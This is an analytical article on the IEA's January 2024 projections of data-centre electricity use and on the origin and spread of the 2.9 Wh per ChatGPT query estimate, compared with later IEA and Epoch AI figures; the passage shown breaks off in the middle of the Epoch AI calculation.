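# The IEA's 2024 data-centre electricity projection and the 2.9 watt-hour ChatGPT query

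## What the IEA reported in January 2024

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation that collects energy statistics, forecasts energy use and advises governments on policy. A group of oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, and it now covers electricity, renewables and efficiency as well as oil, gas and coal. It had 32 member countries and 13 association countries when it published *Electricity 2026* (2026).

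The IEA's *Electricity 2024* (2024) forecasts the world's electricity demand, supply and carbon dioxide emissions through 2026, and includes a study of data centres. The agency estimated that data centres, artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, and that the total could pass 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026. In the same section, it compared the electricity used by a ChatGPT request (2.9 watt-hours) with that used by a Google search (0.3 watt-hours).

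### Units and terms

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in one hour. A 10-watt LED bulb uses 1 Wh every six minutes, a full smartphone battery holds roughly 15 Wh, and bringing a litre of water to the boil takes about 100 Wh. Utilities bill households in kilowatt-hours, which are thousands of watt-hours. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours, enough to supply about 100,000 homes for a year if each uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours, which is close to the American average.

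A data centre is a building that houses servers, storage systems and network equipment, along with the cooling and power supply that keep them running. Servers do the computing. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, some use ordinary processors and others also have graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean for the energy sector* puts the average facility at around 5 to 10 megawatts and large "hyperscale" ones at 100 megawatts or more. A facility drawing a steady 100 megawatts all year would use just under 0.9 TWh.

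### The estimate and its range

Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the data-centre section of the report. The 460 TWh for 2022 was almost 2% of world electricity demand. It averages about 52 gigawatts over the year, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors.

The IEA projected a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a middle projection, or base case, of "just over 800 TWh". It attributed the width of the range to uncertainty about how fast companies would build, how much efficiency would improve, and what would happen in AI and cryptocurrencies. The increase from 2022 would be between 160 and 590 TWh, which the IEA likened to adding a Sweden at the low end and a Germany at the high end.

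All of these totals include cryptocurrencies, which use electricity mainly for "mining", the computation that secures a currency such as Bitcoin. The IEA put cryptocurrency use at about 110 TWh in 2022, as much as the Netherlands consumed, and at around 160 TWh in the 2026 base case. Taking these amounts away leaves the data centres:

| TWh | 2022 | 2026 low | 2026 base case | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
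| Data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies | 460 | 620 | just over 800 | 1,050 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 110 | – | 160 | – |
| Remainder: data centres, including AI | about 350 | – | about 640 | – |

The bottom row is calculated by subtraction from the IEA's rounded figures, not quoted from the IEA. The low and high columns are blank because the 160 TWh for cryptocurrencies belongs to the base case, and cryptocurrency use would differ in the other cases. That use can change quickly. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, cut its electricity demand by 99% in 2022 by changing how it validates transactions. Bitcoin alone used an estimated 120 TWh in 2023.

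The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update*, published in July 2024, put data centres excluding cryptocurrencies at 1 to 1.3% of world electricity demand in 2022. The January report gave 110 TWh as 0.4% of world demand, which implies a total of roughly 27,500 TWh, and 1 to 1.3% of that is about 275 to 360 TWh. The 350 TWh left after the subtraction is within that range, near the top.

In January the IEA gave the world total for 2022 as a single number, but that number was an estimate, as the spread in the July range shows. The IEA later wrote that a lack of reliable data hampers historical estimates in many regions, and noted that published estimates for the United States in 2022 ranged from 1.3% to 4.5% of national demand.

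AI needs no separate subtraction, because AI models run mainly in data centres and the remainder already includes their electricity use. AI was also a small part of the total in the IEA's figures. The agency estimated that the 100,000 units shipped in 2023 by NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, use about 7.3 TWh a year. That is a constant 8.3 kilowatts per unit, so a "unit" must be something like a whole server with several GPUs, not a single chip. The agency expected the AI industry to use at least ten times as much electricity in 2026 as in 2023. From this baseline, that would be about 73 TWh or more, roughly a tenth of the base case.

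The base case attributed most of the growth to ordinary data-centre work rather than AI or cryptocurrencies. Of the projected increase of about 340 TWh between 2022 and 2026, cryptocurrencies accounted for 50 TWh and AI for about 65 TWh, if AI's electricity use grew exactly tenfold. Ordinary data-centre work would have accounted for the remaining 225 TWh or so, about two-thirds of the increase. The IEA projected that AI's use would grow "at least ten times", so its share could have been larger, but its use would have had to grow more than twentyfold to account for half of the increase.

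### The cooling share

In the same section, the IEA wrote that computing takes about 40% of a data centre's electricity and cooling another 40%. It described the remaining 20% inconsistently, as "other associated IT equipment" in one passage and as the power supply system, storage devices and communication equipment in another.

The usual measure of this split is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. If cooling takes 40% of the total, then servers, storage and network equipment can take at most 60%, and the PUE is at least 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. This minimum assumes that all of the leftover 20% goes to computing equipment. On the agency's other description, some of it goes to the power supply, which makes the PUE higher.

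In July 2024 the IEA put the industry's global average power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, at about 1.5 to 1.6 for 2023, and Google's at 1.1. A ratio of 1.5 leaves 33% of the electricity for everything except computing equipment, and 1.6 leaves 37.5%. That share has to cover power losses and lighting as well as cooling, so 40% for cooling alone is too high for an average facility, though an old or badly run one could well reach it. The IEA's later report *Energy demand from AI* also gave computing a larger share, with servers alone at around 60% of electricity demand on average, compared with the 40% for computing in January 2024.

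None of this affects the 460 TWh total, since the IEA did not present it as a calculation from the cooling share. But multiplying that total by 40% to estimate the world's electricity use for cooling data centres gives a figure that is too high.

### How 1,000 TWh became the headline

The IEA's press release for the launch, *Clean sources of generation are set to cover all of the world's* (2024), was about renewables and nuclear power and did not mention data centres. The agency's short account of data centres was in the executive summary, which it published as *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023 but is set to grow*.

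The IEA began the relevant paragraph there by writing that consumption from data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies "could double by 2026". Two sentences later, after giving the figure of 460 TWh for 2022, it wrote that "data centres' total electricity consumption could reach more than 1 000 TWh" in 2026, roughly what Japan consumes. This later sentence omits cryptocurrencies, although the 460 TWh included 110 TWh for them. It also omits the base case and the lower end of the range.

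Both omissions matter. The top of the range, 1,050 TWh, covered all three sectors. For data centres alone to pass 1,000 TWh, cryptocurrencies would have had to use less than 50 TWh, under half their 2022 level, in the scenario with the highest demand. The IEA's July update makes this reading even harder to defend. It put data centres, excluding cryptocurrencies, at 1.5 to 3% of world electricity demand by 2026, which is about 470 to 930 TWh if world demand grows to about 31,000 TWh, as the agency forecast in January.

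The 1,000 TWh figure is about a quarter higher than the IEA's base case for the three sectors combined, and more than 50% higher than the roughly 640 TWh that the base case implies for data centres. "Could double" also exceeds the base case, because doubling 460 TWh gives 920 TWh, while the base case amounted to growth of about three-quarters.

The wording was not false if "data centres" is read as shorthand for the three sectors named at the start of the paragraph, and "could" as referring to the high case. But readers could not tell from the summary alone that the agency's central expectation was about 800 TWh.

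News reports repeated the figure with varying accuracy. Lightwave's *AI and cryptocurrency will double data center energy consumption by 2026* changed "could" to "will" in its headline and attributed the whole 460 TWh to data centres. *IEA report on electricity highlights regional differences in supply and demand*, from the IFRF, a combustion-research organisation, strayed furthest from the source. It reported that "data centres alone" would go from 460 TWh to 1,100 TWh, which is above the top of the IEA's range.

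Bloomberg's *Electricity Demand at Data Centers Could Double in Three Years* (2024) kept the three sectors together but led with the high case, in which demand "could more than double", adding as much as Germany uses. TechRadar's *Data centers are accounting for more and more electricity* compared the increase to "another Germany or Sweden". This preserves both ends of the range, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that the two countries represent high and low projections more than 400 TWh apart.

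*Global data center electricity use to double by 2026*, in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, did better on the main point by calling 1,000 TWh a "worst-case scenario" and giving a range, though it put the lower end at 650 TWh instead of 620. It also left out the base case and, like Lightwave, attributed all 460 TWh to data centres. The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto correctly reported the range as 620 to 1,050 TWh and made clear that it covered three sectors.

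Some of the coverage also named the wrong cause. In the IEA's base case, AI and cryptocurrencies together accounted for only about a third of the increase in electricity use, though both were growing quickly and the IEA discussed them at length. Justine Calma wrote in The Verge that data centres could use twice as much electricity "thanks in large part to cryptocurrencies and artificial intelligence", and DCD reported that the IEA blamed workloads such as AI and cryptocurrency mining.

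### Revisions

The IEA corrected *Electricity 2024* twice in its first months. The front matter is marked "Revised version, January and May 2024" and refers readers to the agency's *Corrigenda* page, which lists the report only by title among the publications corrected that year and does not indicate which figures changed.

BeInCrypto printed a 2026 range of 620 to 1,050 TWh in January, so at least that range predates the May revision. The 650 TWh in DCD may be a misprint. It could also come from the text before the January correction, but the IEA's low-case increase of 160 TWh is consistent only with 620 TWh.

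## How the projection compares with later IEA figures

The IEA's most recent full-year total is for 2025, so its projection for 2026 cannot yet be checked directly. Its estimates for 2024 and 2025 suggest that data centres will use around 560 TWh in 2026. That is somewhat less than the January 2024 base case implied, and little more than half of the 1,000 TWh reported in headlines.

### The later totals

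In July 2024 the IEA gave data-centre electricity use only as shares of world demand. *World Energy Outlook 2024*, the agency's main annual report, later estimated that data centres used 240 to 340 TWh in 2022. The January report's figure for that year, excluding cryptocurrencies, was 350 TWh, just above that range.

In April 2025 the IEA published *Energy and AI*, its first special report on the subject. The report estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030 in its base case. A year later, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projected 950 TWh for 2030.

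The IEA's newest projection, in *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, is roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The figure is from the Stated Policies Scenario, which takes account of policies that governments have adopted or proposed. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) describes it as double the current level, which fits the 485 TWh for 2025. Readers in early 2024 were told to expect 1,000 TWh by 2026, four years earlier than the agency now projects.

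| IEA publication | Estimate | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| *Electricity 2024*, January 2024 | about 350 TWh in 2022 | about 640 TWh in 2026 |
| *Electricity Mid-Year Update*, July 2024 | 1–1.3% of world demand in 2022 | 1.5–3% in 2026 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2024* | 240–340 TWh in 2022 | – |
| *Energy and AI*, April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, April 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
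| *World Energy Outlook 2026*, November 2026 | – | about 1,000 TWh in 2030 |

All of these figures exclude cryptocurrencies, and the first row is the result of the subtraction in the previous section. Without that subtraction, the series would fall from 460 TWh in 2022 to 415 TWh in 2024, wrongly suggesting that data centres used less electricity during a building boom.

### From compiled estimates to a count of servers

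For the January 2024 report, the IEA compiled existing estimates from different sources, which differed in what they covered. For *Energy and AI*, it built a model of the equipment. It mainly used the IT industry's data and near-term projections for server shipments to estimate how many servers are in use and how much power they draw, then added storage, network equipment and cooling. Cooling's share of the total varies most between facilities, from about 7% in an efficient hyperscale data centre to over 30% in a less efficient one that a company runs for itself.

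A model of this kind has an advantage for short-term forecasts because developers can announce any number of data centres but can fill them only with servers that have been built. The advantage is smaller for long-term forecasts, because shipments depend on future demand for AI and how efficient chips become. The IEA's alternative cases for 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if AI spreads slowly and local bottlenecks persist, to more than 1,700 TWh, if it spreads fast and supply chains keep up. The 415 TWh figure for 2024 is also an estimate, and the IEA wrote that there is substantial uncertainty about both current and future data-centre electricity use.

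The estimated sources of growth also changed with the new model. In the January 2024 base case, AI made up less than a quarter of the increase outside cryptocurrencies. In the 2025 report, "accelerated" servers, which have GPUs or similar chips, account for almost half of the increase between 2024 and 2030, and conventional servers for about a fifth. Most of the rest comes from cooling and other equipment that both kinds of server need.

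The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres, its category for facilities built mainly to train and run AI models, rose by 50% in 2025. It expects this use to triple from its 2025 level by 2030, to around 465 TWh. That implies roughly 155 TWh in 2025 and a little over 100 TWh in 2024. By that estimate, these facilities accounted for about 50 TWh of the 70 TWh increase in electricity use across all data centres in 2025.

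In January 2024 the IEA projected that AI would use at least about 73 TWh in 2026, which was probably too low. Its later figure for AI-focused data centres is about twice as high. The later figure covers everything in the building, including cooling, while the earlier one started from the power draw of NVIDIA's servers, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The IEA overestimated other computing by a larger amount, which made its projected total too high. Its base case left about 570 TWh for uses other than AI in 2026, while data centres outside the AI-focused category used about 330 TWh in 2025.

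### The 2026 projection against an extrapolation

A reasonable range for data-centre electricity use in 2026 is about 555 to 567 TWh. This range is extrapolated from the IEA's figures, and the agency has not published it. The lower figure assumes that use grows by a little over 14%, the average annual rate needed to get from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The higher figure assumes that it grows by 17% again.

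*Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the IEA's July update on electricity markets, gives world demand as 28,600 TWh in 2025, growing by 3.6% in 2026. On these figures, data centres would use about 1.9% of the world's electricity in 2026, which is in the lower half of the agency's July 2024 range of 1.5 to 3%.

The extrapolated total is 11 to 13% below the roughly 640 TWh implied by the base case, partly because the starting point was lower. The IEA now estimates that consumption grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, and working back at that rate from 415 TWh in 2024 gives about 330 TWh for 2022 instead of 350. The base case required growth of about 16% a year from 2022 to 2026, which would have produced about 605 TWh from the lower starting point. The starting point therefore explains some 35 TWh of the gap, and slower growth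 explains some 45 TWh. This split is rough because 12% is a five-year average and growth may have varied from year to year. Growth did not reach the forecast rate until 2025.

An error of about an eighth is respectable for a four-year forecast of an industry that mostly does not publish its consumption. The 1,000 TWh version fares much worse, since data centres would have to more than double their electricity use within 2026 to reach it. Despite record investment, the IEA now considers rapid near-term growth less likely than it did, even at rates below that. Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are set to spend 75% more in 2026, but the supply of grid connections, electrical equipment and chips has not kept pace. The agency expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to last at least until the end of 2027. It sees a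 greater chance of consumption exceeding its forecast after 2030, once manufacturers and grid operators have had time to expand.

### The regional forecasts

*Electricity 2024* also forecast demand in the three largest markets, and these forecasts match later IEA figures less closely than the global total does. The IEA expected data centres' electricity use to rise from 200 TWh in 2022 to 260 TWh in 2026 in the United States, and from just under 100 TWh to almost 150 TWh over the same period in the European Union. It expected data centres in China to use about 300 TWh in 2026.

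The regional levels for 2024 can be calculated from the growth that the IEA projected in April 2025. It expected American consumption to rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, by 2030, which implies a 2024 level of about 185 TWh. The same calculation gives about 103 TWh for China and 64 TWh for Europe. The agency's published shares of the 415 TWh total give nearly the same amounts: 45% for the United States (187 TWh), 25% for China (104 TWh) and 15% for Europe (62 TWh). The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives the combined share of the three as about 85%.

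| TWh | January 2024: forecast for 2026 | April 2025: level in 2024 | April 2025: path in 2026 | April 2025: projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 260 | 185 | 245 | 425 |
| China | 300 | 103 | 145 | 280 |
| Europe | almost 150 (EU only) | 64 | 75 | 110 |

The last three columns are calculated from the IEA's rounded increases, and the 2026 path assumes steady percentage growth between 2024 and 2030. The American forecast was close to what the later figures suggest, but the Chinese and European forecasts were about twice as high and exceed even what the IEA now projects for 2030.

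At least part of the Chinese discrepancy comes from differing definitions. The IEA based its Chinese figures on projections by China's State Council, which gave a value for 2020 and a forecast for 2030, and interpolated between them for 2022. In July 2024 it noted that the source may or may not include data transmission networks, the mobile and broadband equipment that carries data between data centres and users, so it gave a range for 2022 of 1.9 to 2.9% of Chinese electricity demand. China used roughly 8,700 TWh that year, so the range is about 165 to 250 TWh. Even the low end is well above the server model's 103 TWh for 2024, so networks may not be the whole explanation.

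The gap for Europe probably arose because the January report used a high estimate. Scope is a weaker explanation here, because the later figure covers a larger area than the EU and is still a third lower. According to the July update, studies put data centres' share of EU electricity demand in 2022 at 1.8 to 3.5%, or about 50 to 95 TWh of roughly 2,700. The January report's "just under 100 TWh" is at the top of that range.

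The regional forecasts were also difficult to reconcile with the report's global total. They add up to about 710 TWh for 2026, which is 70 TWh more than the base case projects for data centres worldwide, even though they omit Japan, India, Southeast Asia and other regions. The sum is below the 800 TWh total that includes cryptocurrencies, but the IEA presented the regional numbers as data-centre consumption. Most likely they came from separate sources with different boundaries, and the agency did not adjust them to match the total. The later figures are therefore a better choice than *Electricity 2024* for a single country.

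### Why estimates differ so much

When the IEA discussed the reliability of such numbers in July 2024, the first problem it gave was missing data. Few countries collect data on the electricity use of data centres, and most of those that do started recently. The EU now requires operators of facilities with at least 500 kilowatts of IT equipment to report their consumption every year, and the first reports were due in September 2024. In the United States, a national survey of commercial buildings includes data centres, but it is voluntary and covers them incompletely.

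Cryptocurrency mining has the same problem. The US Energy Information Administration began a mandatory six-month survey of mining facilities in early 2024 but dropped it after a court case. The 110 TWh subtracted from the 2022 total for mining is therefore an uncertain estimate, and any error in it changes the 350 TWh figure for data centres by the same amount.

Consultancies, banks and industry bodies had projected that data centres would use anywhere from 4 to 10% of American electricity in 2030, and the IEA criticised two of the methods behind these forecasts. One was to pick an annual growth rate and extend it. Small differences in the rate can then produce large differences in the forecast. Over eight years, growth of 10% a year slightly more than doubles consumption, while growth of 20% more than quadruples it.

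Others added up the data centres for which developers had applied to electricity utilities and assumed that all of them would be built. But a developer can apply to several network operators for one project, and each application counts as a separate data centre. Applications can also far exceed what is built. In Texas, large users, mainly data centres, had asked the grid operator for more than 230 gigawatts of connections by January 2026, though demand across the whole Texas grid has never exceeded 85 gigawatts.

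### Fast growth in a few places

The IEA had good reason to draw attention to data centres in January 2024, even though the highest number in its summary will not come true. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA's press release for the April 2026 report, gives 17% growth in data-centre electricity demand, compared with 3% for global electricity demand. The agency expects data-centre demand to grow more than four times as fast through 2030 as demand from all other users combined.

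In the IEA's base case, data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning each add more. Primary aluminium production used about 4% of the world's electricity in 2024, more than the IEA projects data centres will use in 2030.

Unlike electric vehicles, data centres cluster, so a few grids supply most of their electricity. They used 18% of Ireland's electricity in 2022, compared with little more than 1% globally. The Irish figure is more reliable than most because the country's statistics office publishes metered consumption. The grid around Dublin became so crowded that the authorities set conditions on new connections in late 2021. Singapore, where data centres took about 7% of national electricity in 2020, stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022. The Netherlands has barred new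 hyperscale facilities from most locations since January 2024.

The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that American electricity use will grow by close to 2% a year from 2026 to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centres as a major driver. Data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours per American in 2024. The agency projects that this will rise to more than 1,200 by the end of the decade, about a tenth of what an American household uses in a year.

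## Where the 2.9 Wh and 0.3 Wh figures came from

The 2.9 Wh that the IEA gave for a ChatGPT request is a calculation, not a measurement. Alex de Vries, a PhD candidate at VU Amsterdam and founder of the research company Digiconomist, calculated it starting from another firm's model of what ChatGPT cost to run. The calculation appears in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), his commentary in the energy journal *Joule*. The 0.3 Wh for a Google search is Google's own figure, from January 2009.

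The IEA does not seem to have used either figure in its data-centre projection. It compared them in the full report, but not in the executive summary, to illustrate how AI could affect search engines' electricity use. It then wrote that sales of AI servers and their rated power allow a more comprehensive forecast.

### From the IEA back to de Vries

The IEA names no source for the comparison in the passage that Open Legal Blog Archive reproduces, but the surrounding numbers suggest that it came from de Vries. Both texts give 9 billion Google searches a day, a 95% market share for NVIDIA and 100,000 NVIDIA servers delivered in 2023. De Vries calculated that those servers could use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year, and the IEA's figure of 7.3 TWh is the midpoint of that range.

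De Vries had written "at most, 2.9 Wh per request". The IEA dropped "at most" and compared the figure with the average for a typical Google search, so it presented an upper limit as a typical value.

### The calculation

De Vries took the number of servers from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, published ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Patel and Ahmad (February 2023) estimated what it would cost Google to answer searches with a chatbot. They first had to estimate ChatGPT's cost, which they called "a tricky proposition" because many of the inputs were unknown.

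They assumed 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day. They estimated that this would take 3,617 servers with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, or 28,936 GPUs. At an assumed $1 per GPU per hour, the hardware cost $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents per response. They believed the result was about right but invited readers to challenge the assumptions.

De Vries converted the servers into electricity:

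- 3,617 servers × 6.5 kilowatts × 24 hours = 564 megawatt-hours a day
- 564 megawatt-hours ÷ 195 million requests = 2.9 Wh per request

Elsewhere in the commentary, de Vries gives 6.5 kilowatts as the power of an A100 server "operating at full capacity". The calculation is therefore based on every server running at full power all the time. But Patel and Ahmad had assumed that the hardware would be idle half the time, and an idle server draws less than its maximum. If idle servers drew no power, the result would be about 1.45 Wh. Under their assumptions, the true figure is between that and 2.9 Wh, which is why the sentence needs the words "at most".

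Leaving out cooling and power losses makes the estimate too low. They would add 10% at the power usage effectiveness of 1.1 that Google reported, and 50 to 60% at the industry average of 1.5 to 1.6, which would raise the figure for servers at full power to between 4.4 and 4.6 Wh per request. So 2.9 Wh is an upper limit for the servers alone. With both corrections, the same model gives 1.6 to 4.6 Wh. De Vries mentioned idle time and cooling later in the commentary, as caveats to a forecast for all AI servers, but did not apply them to the ChatGPT figure.

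The estimate of 195 million requests hardly affects the 2.9 Wh figure, though it looks like the weakest input because it is the product of two guesses. Patel and Ahmad based their model on the computing needed for a single response, so doubling the requests would have doubled the servers, and dividing the electricity use by the number of requests would still have given 2.9 Wh.

The estimate depends on how long a GPU works on each response. The cost model's figures come to 12.8 seconds of one GPU's time, including idle time. At about 810 watts per GPU, that uses 2.9 Wh, and at $1 per GPU-hour, it costs 0.36 cents. The electricity figure is therefore the cost estimate converted to different units. Its accuracy depends on the assumptions behind the 12.8 seconds, mainly the size of the language model and the length of the messages, which later estimates revised.

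As their one outside check, Patel and Ahmad wrote that their result fitted public remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Altman had put computing costs at "a couple or more cents per conversation". Six responses at 0.36 cents each would cost about two cents, so the two figures are compatible, but this is a loose check on cost and doesn't directly test electricity use.

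### The same estimate, tripled

De Vries also gave a range of 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for a Google search answered by AI, which suggests that 2.9 Wh might be too low. But the upper end is the same estimate divided by the wrong number of searches.

Patel and Ahmad calculated that Google would need 512,821 servers to put ChatGPT into every search. They got this number by scaling up the ChatGPT estimate to Google's search traffic, which they assumed was about 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. De Vries calculated that the servers would use 80 GWh a day, or 29.2 TWh a year, but divided the daily total by 9 billion searches instead of 27.6 billion. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh per search again.

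The lower end, 6.9 Wh, uses a separate estimate from New Street Research, an investment research firm, which calculated that Google would need about 400,000 servers. De Vries also divided the electricity use of those servers by 9 billion searches.

### Google's 0.3 Wh

Google (2009) estimated that an average search used 0.0003 kilowatt-hours (0.3 Wh) and produced 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide. It published the estimate to rebut a claim that a typical search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle and produced 7 grams. Google wrote that each server handling a query works on it for a few thousandths of a second, and that the total also includes work done beforehand, such as building the search index. In a follow-up that May, *Energy and the Internet* (2009), Google credited the figure to its engineers and rounded it to 1 kilojoule.

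The 0.3 Wh figure is better founded for its own time than the 2.9 Wh figure, because Google was in a position to know. But Google published no calculation with the January statement and did not say whether the figure included cooling.

The larger problem with the 0.3 Wh figure is that it dates from 2009. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) objects that search engines then matched words, whereas current ones use transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. That would raise the energy per search, while more efficient chips and buildings would lower it. Without a newer figure from Google, nobody outside the company could tell which effect was larger, so in 2023 the search figure in the "ten times" ratio was as uncertain as the ChatGPT figure.

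The two figures also differ in how they treat preparatory work. Google's includes indexing the web, but de Vries's excludes training the chatbot's model.

### The other route to "ten times"

The claim that a chatbot answer takes ten times as much as a search predates the 2.9 Wh and 0.3 Wh figures and has a separate origin, although the ratio between them is 9.7. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. The story was about financial cost, and VOA, which carried it, also reported that Hennessy expected fine-tuning to reduce the expense quickly.

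De Vries multiplied Google's 0.3 Wh by ten and got "approximately 3 Wh per LLM interaction". He then noted that this agreed with the 2.9 Wh from the SemiAnalysis model.

The agreement is weak evidence, because a ratio of costs need not equal a ratio of electricity use. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 564 megawatt-hours in de Vries's calculation would cost about $56,000 a day, 8% of the hardware cost in the SemiAnalysis model. The ratio also depends on which costs one counts. Patel and Ahmad estimated that a Google search costs 1.06 cents, including its share of the business's operating expenses, which is about three times their estimate for the computing behind a ChatGPT response. Hennessy presumably meant a narrower set of costs, such as computing alone.

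Luccioni and colleagues add that Hennessy was speaking second-hand, since he had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing. They trace the popular figure only through his remark and Google's 2009 post. Those two sources explain the round 3 Wh, but the IEA's 2.9 Wh came through SemiAnalysis.

### What de Vries was arguing

The per-request figure was a small part of the commentary. De Vries wanted researchers to pay more attention to inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. He cited a review of 98 papers on AI's environmental sustainability in which 49 focused on training and only 17 on inference.

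He also warned against extreme forecasts in either direction. In his worst case, Google's AI alone would use as much electricity as Ireland, but he thought this unlikely to happen quickly because NVIDIA could not promptly supply the half a million servers needed, which would cost Google around $100 billion. He preferred to forecast from NVIDIA's sales, and on that basis described the electricity use of AI servers delivered in 2023 as "almost negligible" compared with that of all data centres. He calculated that the 1.5 million servers NVIDIA might ship in 2027 could use 85 to 134 TWh a year.

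That was hardly alarmist, given that the IEA's later figures imply AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, although this total includes cooling and servers from earlier years.

De Vries's best evidence for the energy use of a single query was a measurement of a different model, BLOOM, which is open and about the size of GPT-3. It had used 914 kilowatt-hours to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. Epoch AI, a research institute, later pointed out that this was a research deployment that had little traffic and did not process requests in batches as commercial services do. BLOOM's figure was therefore probably high for a service like ChatGPT.

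In late 2023 it was reasonable to conclude from this evidence that a ChatGPT response used roughly one to five watt-hours, and probably more than a search. The evidence did not support a figure as precise as 2.9 Wh. OpenAI had published no better estimate, and de Vries suggested that regulators consider requiring disclosure. Even a good estimate for early 2023 would have needed updating as models and chips changed.

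### The IEA's 10 TWh search example

The IEA used the two figures to work out what would happen if Google answered every search the way ChatGPT does. With 9 billion searches a day, it wrote, "this would require almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year". The arithmetic is as follows:

| | Per search | Per year, at 9 billion searches a day |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style answer | 2.9 Wh | 9.5 TWh |
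| Ordinary Google search | 0.3 Wh | 1.0 TWh |
| Difference | 2.6 Wh | 8.5 TWh |

"Almost 10 TWh" matches the total, so the IEA seems to have forgotten to subtract the electricity that searches already used. The additional amount is 8.5 TWh, about 1% of what the IEA projected in its base case for data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies in 2026.

The slip is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of searches. With Patel and Ahmad's figure of 27.6 billion searches a day, the extra electricity would be about 26 TWh.

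S&P Global quoted the IEA's sentence in January 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030* reported that Google would use "at least 11 terawatt-hours". That figure probably comes from adding the 1 TWh for existing searches to the IEA's 10 TWh. Taking "additional" literally leads to this sum, which counts the existing searches twice.

### How the comparison spread

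In May 2024 two widely read reports gave the comparison new authority. Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024) opened with it and credited the IEA. *Powering Intelligence* (2024), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit that works with electricity companies, took it directly from de Vries and also reproduced his figure of 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for AI-powered searches. EPRI forecast American data-centre demand by extending annual growth rates of 3.7 to 15%, which did not require the per-query figures.

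EPRI kept some of the original caution in its report, writing that AI queries "are estimated to require" ten times the electricity. In its press release, EPRI (2024) shortened this to "require approximately ten times".

Journalists then cited these organisations as the source of the figures. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) attributed the tenfold difference to "recent reports by Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute". Both reports relied on the same division by 195 million, although the wording suggests two independent findings. Trindade Pereira (2025) repeated the comparison in Euronews in March 2025, along with the "additional" 10 TWh, and that August Euronews (2025) still attributed the 2.9 Wh estimate to an EPRI study.

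| Publication | Figure for ChatGPT | Source credited |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, October 2023 | at most 2.9 Wh | SemiAnalysis |
| IEA, January 2024 | 2.9 Wh | none in the passage |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2024 | 2.9 Wh | IEA |
| EPRI, May 2024 | 2.9 Wh, as an estimate | de Vries |
| The Star, June 2024 | 2.9 Wh | EPRI |
| Trindade Pereira, March 2025 | 2.9 Wh | EPRI |

To measure how widely the claim had spread, Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption", all published by 11 April 2025. Of these, 53 gave 3 Wh per query or said that ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Another 22 gave other precise figures, such as comparisons with household electricity use, which the researchers thought probably came from the same 3 Wh estimate. Only five explicitly called for caution or more transparency.

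The researchers describe the 75 articles in the first two groups as giving estimates "without mentioning uncertainties or even citing the sources". The claim about sources is too harsh on some of them. The researchers' example from the group of 53, Trindade Pereira's article, does name a source. A reader who followed it to EPRI would have found a reference to de Vries, but would have found the words "at most" only in de Vries's commentary.

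## Epoch AI's recalculation and the estimates that followed

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the 2.9 Wh figure then in circulation. Most later estimates for ordinary text queries on the main chatbots are between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Queries with long documents use far more, as do reasoning models and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The evidence on agents is especially limited.

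### The calculation

Epoch AI calculated how much arithmetic an answer takes, then how long a chip needs to do it and how much power the chip draws. Its example was GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time.

- 500 tokens × 100 billion active parameters × 2 operations = 100 trillion operations
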